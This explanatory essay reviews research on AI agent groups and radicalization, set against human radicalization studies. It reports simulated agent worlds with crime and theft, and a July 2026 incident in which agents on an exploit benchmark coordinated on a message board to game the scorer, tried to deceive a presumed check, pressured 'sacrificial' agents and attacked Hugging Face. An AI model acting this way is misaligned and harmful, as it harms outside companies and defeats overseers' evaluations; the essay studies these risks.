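The Gemini and Grok worlds each had about 46 recorded crimes a day, so Gemini's total is higher mainly because its world lasted longer. GPT-5 mini's agents committed few crimes, but they also did too little to stay alive.

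The world with the most agreement was also the most peaceful, so agreement need not lead to extreme behaviour. Emergence AI suggests that Claude's agents were rubber-stamping proposals. They may also have proposed only things that nobody minded. On average, fewer than six of the ten agents voted on each proposal, and the votes alone don't show whether discussion had changed anyone's position.

Sources differ on which world's agents disagreed most. Gizmodo names Gemini's world, and Fortune (2026) names the mixed one. Rejected proposals are also a poor measure of dissent, because a proposal with 65% support would still fall short of the 70% needed to pass.

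The published totals can't show whether Gemini's agents drove each other to crime, because all ten agents in that world ran on the same model. Replacing Gemini with Claude changes both each agent's own tendencies and the behaviour of its neighbours. If every Gemini agent committed an average of 4.55 crimes a day regardless of what the others did, ten of them would reach about 683 in 15 days. Ten agents that began almost law-abiding and provoked each other a little more each day could reach the same total.

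A graph of crimes per day would help, since the first group's rate would stay level and the second group's would rise. Emergence AI reports repeated escalation late in the Gemini run. But a rising crime rate could also come from energy shortages, or from agents learning what more of their tools could do.

Repeating the runs helps show whether an outcome was due to luck. One early theft might set off a chain of retaliation that would not happen in another run. Ten agents that share such a history count as one observation of a group, not ten. Emergence AI ran each world several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but its figures come from one representative run and it doesn't report how much the others varied. Even a repeatable outcome could result from the model's own tendencies, from interaction or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to put one Gemini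 agent among neighbours whose behaviour they controlled, or give each of ten agents its own town.

The mixed world comes closest to such a test. Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but they resorted to intimidation and theft in the mixed world, so their surroundings apparently affected their behaviour. According to Emergence AI, agents that behave well among themselves may pick up harmful norms from their neighbours when they have to compete with them or stay alive. But learning a norm and trying to survive are different explanations. An agent that steals only because its neighbours have taken what it needs should stop when energy is plentiful, whereas one that has adopted a norm of stealing might continue. The company doesn't present its examples as causal claims about the models.

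Riethmüller reports in *Research simulation* that the company's researchers described the Gemini world as a kind of "shared hallucination". The phrase suggests that the agents confirmed each other's false beliefs, but counting crimes can't show whether they did.

It is hard to infer agents' motives from these records. For example, after governance and relationships in its world broke down, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira described this as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Other agents may have talked Mira into it, or the model may have written a tragic ending for the character it was playing.

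### The July 2026 message board

The largest of these records comes from a test in which the agents were not supposed to interact. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit known weaknesses in software. Some found a place to leave messages for each other, and many of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

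*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July, using more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

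About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal OpenAI model, so the conversation on the board was mostly between copies of the same model. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The exchange began on 8 July, when an agent asked for help after correctly concluding that its task was impossible. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited in the intended way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

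The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would also check how they had reached the answer. They spent days trying to deceive this check, although OpenAI was not using one and they could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

The first agents' reading of the paper was reasonable but mistaken. Agents that arrived later also got this reading from the board, where others treated it as established. It was hard to correct because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act. As a result, hundreds of agents organized their work around the same premise, which is the closest the incident came to an echo.

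#### Recruitment

A newer agent became the main early coordinator. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

Some assignments required an agent to risk failing its own task to gather information for the others. The coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) describes the recruitment of "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs.

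One recruiter told an agent that it would suffer "NO scoring value loss", because it had already seen an illegitimate answer and would supposedly fail anyway. The recruiter added that the experiment would save hundreds of others and asked the agent to honour its commitment. Most of this message is an argument, and a fairly good one if the agents were right about the scorer, but the appeal to a commitment adds social pressure. A single message can't show whether the argument or the pressure had more effect.

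Some agents accepted the risk, but the agent that first proposed one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer. It had calculated that the experiment was too likely to ruin its score and would reveal too little.

#### Agreement

Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours on 11 July, after one agent made a technical breakthrough and another reproduced it and posted the result. Wijk and colleagues calculated the higher figure for 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of these may have taken part only briefly. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

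The agents' behavior converged quickly, but this doesn't show that they copied one another. Several hundred instances of one model, all with similar goals, might each make the same choice after reading the same news, without knowing what the others had chosen. The board would still have mattered in that case, because the agents got the news from it.

The board's mailboxes show how independent invention can look like imitation. An agent created the first known mailbox on 9 July, and nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another's mailbox and set up its own the same way. An observer with only the dates would probably have assumed that the idea spread by imitation from the start.

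#### Motive

According to their written reasoning, the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, and some hoped to find solutions to their tasks or resources that they could share. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent, about to set up an experiment whose result it would never see, reasoned that this was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

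In less than three days, the agents went from asking for advice to attacking an outside company. Their goal of passing the test changed much less, and nothing in these reasons suggests growing hostility toward Hugging Face. The early coordinator apparently lost interest in the attack when the agents it had assigned found no connection to its own task, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

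#### Dissent

The board's conventions let an agent post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan. One agent wanted to take over a job from another that had stopped responding. It announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected, and the other agent later thanked it. In a riskier case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and then treated silence as consent.

In these exchanges, the agents discussed how to coordinate the work, not whether to do it. A few agents did object to all or part of the attack. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to manipulate people, although it had made the breakthrough that drew hundreds of others into the attack. There were probably more refusals than the messages show, since an agent that disapproved could return to its own task without posting anything.

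#### Other possible causes

Agents facing impossible tasks had already started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, according to one researcher, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Agents had been using similar boards during training since May, so this group did not start the habit.

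Still, interaction must explain part of what happened. Wijk and colleagues judge that the board achieved things even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. An agent working alone would also have no reason to risk its score to inform others.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They also had no access to the main model, so they could not give the same impossible tasks to fully isolated copies and count how many would attack an outside company on their own.

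## How far this matches radicalization in human groups

In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently without growing hostile to it. Whether this counts as radicalization depends on how the word is defined. *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) defines it as change in beliefs, feelings and behaviour that increasingly justifies violence between groups and demands sacrifice for one's own group. Experiments on group polarization usually measure only beliefs.

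The two psychologists describe twelve mechanisms at three levels:

| Level | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal victimization | Someone seeks revenge for harm to themselves or people close to them |
| Individual | Political grievance | Someone reacts to political events, often alone |
| Individual | Slippery slope | Small tasks lead to larger ones, and each makes the next easier to justify |
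| Individual | Love | People follow friends, partners or relatives who have already joined |
| Group | Extremity shift | Like-minded people move further in the direction they already lean |
| Group | Isolation and threat | Members can trust only each other, so no outside standards compete with the group's |
| Group | Competition for supporters | Rival groups use more radical action to win the same sympathizers |
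| Group | Competition with the state | Repression drives off the less committed and hardens the rest |
| Group | Competition within the group | Members fight over status and opinion until the group breaks up |
| Mass | Jujitsu politics | An attack provokes a response that turns sympathizers into supporters |
| Mass | Hate | In a long conflict, people stop seeing the enemy as human |
| Mass | Martyrdom | One member's sacrifice inspires others |

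Group polarization, or extremity shift, is only one of the twelve mechanisms of radicalization. Ten of them operate where people identify with a group and react to a threat against it. *Pathways Toward Radicalization* adds that most depend on a back-and-forth between the radicalized and their enemy. Self-conversations and most opinion simulations contain no enemy, so a group of agents that stays moderate in them might still radicalize in a conflict.

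### Friends and ideas

Researchers disagree about how much ideas matter compared with social ties. Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, studied 172 participants in anti-Western jihad for his 2004 book *Understanding Terror Networks*. He found that family and friendship were central to how they joined. "It's a group phenomenon," he told the Los Angeles Times in *Social Bonds Pull Muslim Youth to Jihad, Expert Says*. According to Penn Press' *Sageman's Deadly "Bunch of Guys"*, he concluded that ideology and political grievances played a minimal role in the early stages of enlistment. Some recruits took up the ideology only after following friends or relatives into a militant group.

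Other accounts give ideas a larger role. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) reviews two of them. A 2007 New York Police Department report treats violence as a natural extension of jihadist ideology, and Quintan Wiktorowicz studied a British activist group whose members came to believe that their salvation depended on supporting jihad. Sageman's own later book, *Leaderless Jihad* (2008), names four factors behind violence, and only one of them is contact with other people. The others are the belief that the West is at war with Islam, personal experience of discrimination, and moral outrage.

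Sageman's 172 cases can't settle the dispute because all of them had joined, so they don't show how many people with militant friends stayed out. A 2010 study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. Both groups distrusted their governments and had experienced some exclusion. The terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam, and their path to violence often involved peer pressure and a code of honour. This fits Sageman's emphasis on social ties better than the view that immersion in an ideology leads to violence. But the samples were small, and the researchers interviewed many of the radicals while relying on court records and news reports for the terrorists.

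### From opinion to action

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) separate radical opinion from radical action and picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathizers and people who consider violence justified, to those who feel personally obliged to use it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. People can skip levels, and someone near the top of one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other.

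Polls suggest that about 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain consider suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam sometimes or often justified, which is about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who act is perhaps in the hundreds. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. Some people also join in violence for love, status or revenge without holding radical ideas.

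The July attack looks more like this last case, since the agents' written reasoning contains no radical cause. By contrast, Opus 4's talk of cosmic unity is at most an extreme opinion and leads to no action. Asking agents only to rate statements would miss behaviour like the July attack.

### Repeating the classic experiment

Liu and colleagues modelled one of their simulations on Moscovici and Zavalloni's study of French students. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, averaging 1.5, on the students' scale from −3 to +3. They discussed a question until they agreed, then each gave its own rating.

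While choosing these settings, the researchers tried three sets of starting ratings, with twelve discussions for each. None polarized the group. With the widest spread, from 0 to 3, the consensus moved 0.58 points toward the centre.

The main experiment covered 24 combinations of model and prompt wording, divided equally among DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B. The average individual rating changed by −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across the combinations and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.15. The French students' average opinion of de Gaulle rose by 0.28 on the same scale, which is outside that interval. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the 24 runs shared three models and a few wordings, and one wording gave an average change of −0.44.

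Liu and colleagues then added one sentence at a time to every agent's instructions, each expressing a possible cause of polarization or, for conformity, of moderation:

| Added instruction | Effect on the shift | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5 |
| Say what you think instead of settling in the middle | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Agree more easily with arguments you haven't heard before | +0.19 | 2.3 |
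| Care about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| Treat it as a question of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Avoid being the one who holds up the group | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last effect was statistically clear, and it made the groups less extreme. The first instruction more than doubled the amount of discussion but barely changed the ratings.

These discussions were very short, averaging 2.5 speaking turns among four agents, so on average more than one agent said nothing. The researchers also assigned the starting ratings. A student who rated de Gaulle at 2 presumably had reasons, but an agent assigned a 2 may have no more reasons than one assigned a 1. This set-up didn't reproduce the human result, but longer discussions among agents with real leanings might.

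### Conformity, polarization and fragmentation

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, tried to measure all three outcomes in one experiment. Groups of agents (the paper gives the group size as both five and six) took turns posting on a simulated forum for five rounds about questions such as whether governments should adopt strict environmental policies. Each agent had a persona with a starting stance. The researchers scored stances from −2 to 2 and ran each setting 25 times.

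They counted a change of stance as conformity if it moved an agent toward the majority, and divided the number of such changes by the number of opportunities to change. The other two measures were

P = the average of |s| over all agents

F = 1 − |S − O| / (S + O)

where s is an agent's stance, S is the share of agents in favour and O is the share opposed. P measures polarization and runs from 0, when everyone is neutral, to 2, when everyone is at an extreme. F measures fragmentation and runs from 0, when all agents who take a side are on the same one, to 1, when the sides are equal.

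| Models | Conformity | Rise in P over five rounds | Final F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | Mostly 10–20% | Relatively high | Low, but 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B |
| Larger open models | Mostly 10–20% | Relatively high | Low, but 0.74 for Qwen2.5 72B |
| Commercial chat models | Mostly 10–20%, with GPT-4o highest at 19.45% | Lowest | Higher overall, but 0.13 for GPT-4o |
| Reasoning models | Lower, with o1-mini at 3.13% | Between the others | Higher, with some agents still strongly opposed |

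An F of 0.74 means that the agents that took a side split about 63% to 37%, and an F of 0.13 means they split about 93% to 7%. According to the paper's abstract, smaller models conform more, but the most conformist model was GPT-4o, which isn't small.

Lin and colleagues conclude that agents can reproduce group polarization. Their measure, P, doesn't establish this because it ignores which side an agent is on. If four agents move from −1, 0, 0 and 1 to −2, −2, 2 and 2, P rises from 0.5 to 2, although the group has split and its mean is still zero. F also ignores how strong the agents' views are and how many agents hold them. One mild supporter and one mild opponent among four neutral agents score the same as three strong supporters facing three strong opponents. An arithmetic error in the paper's worked example gives P as 0.83, when the formula gives about 1.

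In the open models, the rise in P came with a move toward supporting the proposal. That might be polarization, or it might be a tendency to agree with proposals, which may also have moved the Llama agents in Berjawi and colleagues' simulations. A no-discussion control, or proposals worded in both directions, would help distinguish the two. The personas may also have mattered, since one included an instruction to support the proposal until the agent met strong counterarguments.

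*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares model groups with human discussion, and the result in its title is consistent with the compromises in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

### Agents that set out to persuade

Agents can become more extreme when a partner tries to make them so. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) tested target agents in conversation with influencer agents and compared persuasion with a control condition. It covers all three parts of McCauley and Moskalenko's definition:

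- **Beliefs:** The targets came to regard their beliefs as more important.
- **Feelings:** The gap widened between how they rated supporters and opponents of their view.
- **Behaviour:** They committed more money and time and were more willing to go to war.

Persuasion had these effects even when the influencers had no prescribed tactic. Support for violent protest, however, fell at first both with and without persuasion. It was slightly but significantly higher with persuasion only after about ten turns, and even then it may have been lower than at the start.

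This experiment is stronger evidence of radicalization than transcripts of two agents praising each other, because it includes a control and measures more than opinion. But an agent in a conversation has no money or free time to give up, so its commitments are probably only statements. The influencers also had a goal that ordinary conversation partners lack. The experiment shows that agents are open to radicalization by a determined persuader, but it doesn't show that groups of agents radicalize by themselves.

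*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) places extremist agents among ordinary ones. The extremists' system prompts include an instruction never to change their views, so their extremism is an imitation produced by instructions. The ordinary agents receive no such instruction, and their responses typically change more than the extremists' do. Plain averaging of views predicts the same pattern, so ordinary influence is enough to explain it.

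### The human mechanisms one at a time

#### One-sided arguments

Agents respond to one-sided arguments from an influencer, so they have a counterpart to this mechanism. It is less clear whether it operates among like-minded agents that nobody has told to persuade. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, instructing agents to agree with unfamiliar arguments increased the shift by 0.19 points. The published figures imply a 90% interval from about −0.02 to 0.40, so the experiment can't rule out an effect larger than the students' shift on de Gaulle. Even a clear effect wouldn't show that agents behave this way by default, because it would have come from an instruction.

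#### The wish for approval

In human groups, the wish for approval can make members more extreme as well as bring them into agreement. Members who are more extreme than average in the direction the group favours win admiration, so they have more influence and change their own views less. McCauley and Moskalenko's example is the Weather Underground, an American anti-war group of the 1970s, whose members competed to be the most radical until the group turned to terrorism.

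Agents show something like the conformist half of this. They adopt majority answers and pick up flattery from one another, whether or not they have anything like a wish to fit in. But conformity draws members only as far as the group's position, and Liu and colleagues' instruction to conform made groups more moderate. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, agreeable populations did end further from neutral than average ones, but the agents were agreeable because of their assigned personas, so they were partly imitating agreeable people. None of these experiments measured whether agents admire extreme members or compete to be extreme themselves.

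#### Group identity

Agents show something like group identity with very little prompting. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites work in which agents sorted into arbitrarily named groups favoured their own group when dividing points. In its own experiments, eight agents split into two such groups allocated points over ten rounds. The influence of past interactions grew over the rounds, then levelled off at a point that differed between models. Group labels also made Sonnet 5 agents converge less in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' populations.

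The evidence supports favouritism toward a labelled group, but not yet a willingness to suffer or do harm for that group. Giving one's own group a few more points is much milder than hatred, and an agent loses nothing by giving hypothetical points. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* also cites an audit which found that most reported collective effects in agent societies disappear or reverse under proper controls.

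#### Grievance

Alex Imas, Jeremy Nguyen and Andy Hall tested something close to grievance in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. They gave agents different work and treatment without any ideological prompting, then surveyed their political attitudes. According to Fortune's *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*, they ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They varied conditions such as the manager's tone, how equal the rewards were and the stakes of the job.

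Agents given grinding, repetitive tasks sometimes became more likely to doubt the legitimacy of the system they worked in. When the researchers asked agents for tweets and opinion pieces about politics at the end of the work, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most characteristic of those given the grinding tasks.

Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026) quotes the researchers as finding no big differences based on how they treated or paid the agents. A person would probably resent unfair pay at least as much as dull work. Some of the differences they did find appeared in only one of the three models. The researchers suggest that agents learn from human writing to act out the attitudes people express about their working conditions. If so, a complaint could appear as soon as the situation resembles a bad job, without any resentment building up.

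Agents therefore say things that resemble grievance in a limited way. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, a personal grievance is unlikely to lead someone to sacrifice for a group unless they see it as part of the group's grievance. The word "unionize" hints at this link between personal and group grievance, but a survey and an opinion piece can't show that an agent would act on it.

#### Costly commitment

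People who have harmed someone or made a sacrifice often find reasons why it was right, and those reasons make it easier to go further. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter left the room and an actor posing as a fellow participant proposed a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The shocks rose in steps of 15 volts, so anyone who refused to give 315 volts had to question having just given 300. Twenty percent of participants went all the way to 450 volts.

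None of the agent experiments isolates this effect. Persuaded agents promised more money and time, but they did so in response to arguments rather than earlier promises. On the July message board, agents accepted growing risks and some gave up their own scores, but the expected benefit to the others could explain this without a slippery slope. The closest result is from *Silent Dissent*, where Qwen agents were much less likely to abandon their earlier answers if they could see them. This kept the agents at their existing positions but did not push them further.

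A direct test would be to ask some agents to take a small harmful step before a larger one and ask others to take only the larger one. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* covers a related question by letting agents pay to display their group's badge or to leave a group that persecutes them. Payment would show that an agent accepts a cost, but researchers would also need to check whether paying strengthens its attachment to the group.

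#### Cutting outside ties

Isolation makes a group powerful because its members no longer belong to other groups with competing moral standards. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) also lists "unfreezing", a loss of social connections that opens someone to new ideas and comrades.

Agents in a self-conversation have no outside ties to lose, because the software isolates them from the start. They share the isolation of radicalized human groups but not the process that produces it. The effect of this isolation would be easy to measure by running the same groups with and without occasional messages from outside. There is some reason to expect a difference, since ordinary requests brought a role-playing model back to its usual manner in one of Lu and colleagues' conversations.

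### Whether a shift lasts

The French students' shift outlasted their discussion. An agent's parameters don't change while it talks, so its shift exists only in the text it rereads. If the software clears that text, the agent starts the next conversation without the shift. But the tendency to shift remains, so a model that reaches the same end state from most openings will probably reach it again.

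Memory is one way for a shift to outlast a conversation. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* asked agents to write instructions for future agents, and some passed on their new attitudes. This comes closest to a test of persistence, but a later agent also has to read the note, adopt its attitude and keep it under different conditions. To test this, researchers could give the notes to agents with light, varied work and compare them with agents given notes from contented predecessors.

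Research on iterated learning suggests such attitudes would fade, because a chain of notes should drift toward the model's own biases. They might last if every new agent also gets grinding work, but then the work would sustain them as much as the notes would. A shared record that nobody deletes could preserve a belief longer, as the July board did with the mistaken belief about the scorer.

A shift could also become permanent through later training. If a developer trained a new model on transcripts of shifted agents, the training could build the shift into the model's parameters, and every instance would then start with it. This might happen by accident if agents' public posts end up in later models' training data. An experiment could train one copy of a model on transcripts from before a shift and another on transcripts from after it, then question both in fresh conversations. The radicalization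 experiments described above did not include this step, so they don't show whether a temporary shift can become permanent.

### The reassurance argument

The research on friendship and group pressure suggests a reassuring argument about AI:

1. People radicalize mainly through social processes, not by reasoning alone.
2. Those processes depend on social drives, such as the wish for approval, loyalty to friends and anger on behalf of a group.
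3. AI models lack these drives.
4. Without these drives, reasoning does not lead to radicalization.
5. A reasoning AI will therefore not radicalize.

The first premise has considerable support, though people sometimes radicalize alone and researchers still dispute the role of ideas. The second is only partly true, because one-sided arguments and amplification can make opinions more extreme even when people aren't seeking approval.

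It is hard to tell whether the third premise is true, because nobody can yet infer a drive from a model's behaviour. It may also matter less than it seems, because agents that favour a labelled group and give in to majorities can produce some of the same group effects as people, whatever causes the behaviour.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Good reasoning from a false or one-sided starting point can lead to extreme conclusions. The July agents, for example, attacked a company partly to learn about a check that didn't exist. Lin and colleagues' reasoning models conformed least, but some of their agents also remained strongly opposed until the end. Resisting peers helps an agent stay moderate in an extreme group, but it also makes an agent that is already extreme harder for moderate peers to influence.

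A further objection is that the argument treats an AI as a lone reasoner. When agents talk to each other, their messages can include arguments, praise, group norms and appeals to loyalty, which are much of what a human group provides. The persuasion experiment shows that such messages can change an agent's beliefs, feelings and stated commitments. On the July board, recruiters appealed to other agents' commitments as well as their reasoning.

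Defenders of the argument can reply that most groups of agents don't use this influence to radicalize each other. The replication of the French experiment produced compromise, the populations studied by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues converged during ordinary discussion, and self-conversations mostly end in loops.

This reply is correct about the conditions that researchers have tested most, but those conditions rarely include an enemy, a grievance or anything to lose. It also proves less than it seems to, because most human groups don't radicalize either, and very few people with radical opinions act on them. Terrorism is a serious problem even though it is rare, so a fair comparison needs the rate at which agents go to extremes, not just their usual behaviour.

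Small experiments can't establish that radicalization is rare. Even if none of Liu and colleagues' 24 baseline groups had become more extreme, the true rate could be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. The rate can also vary greatly with the circumstances. On the July board, more than half the agents took part in the attack.
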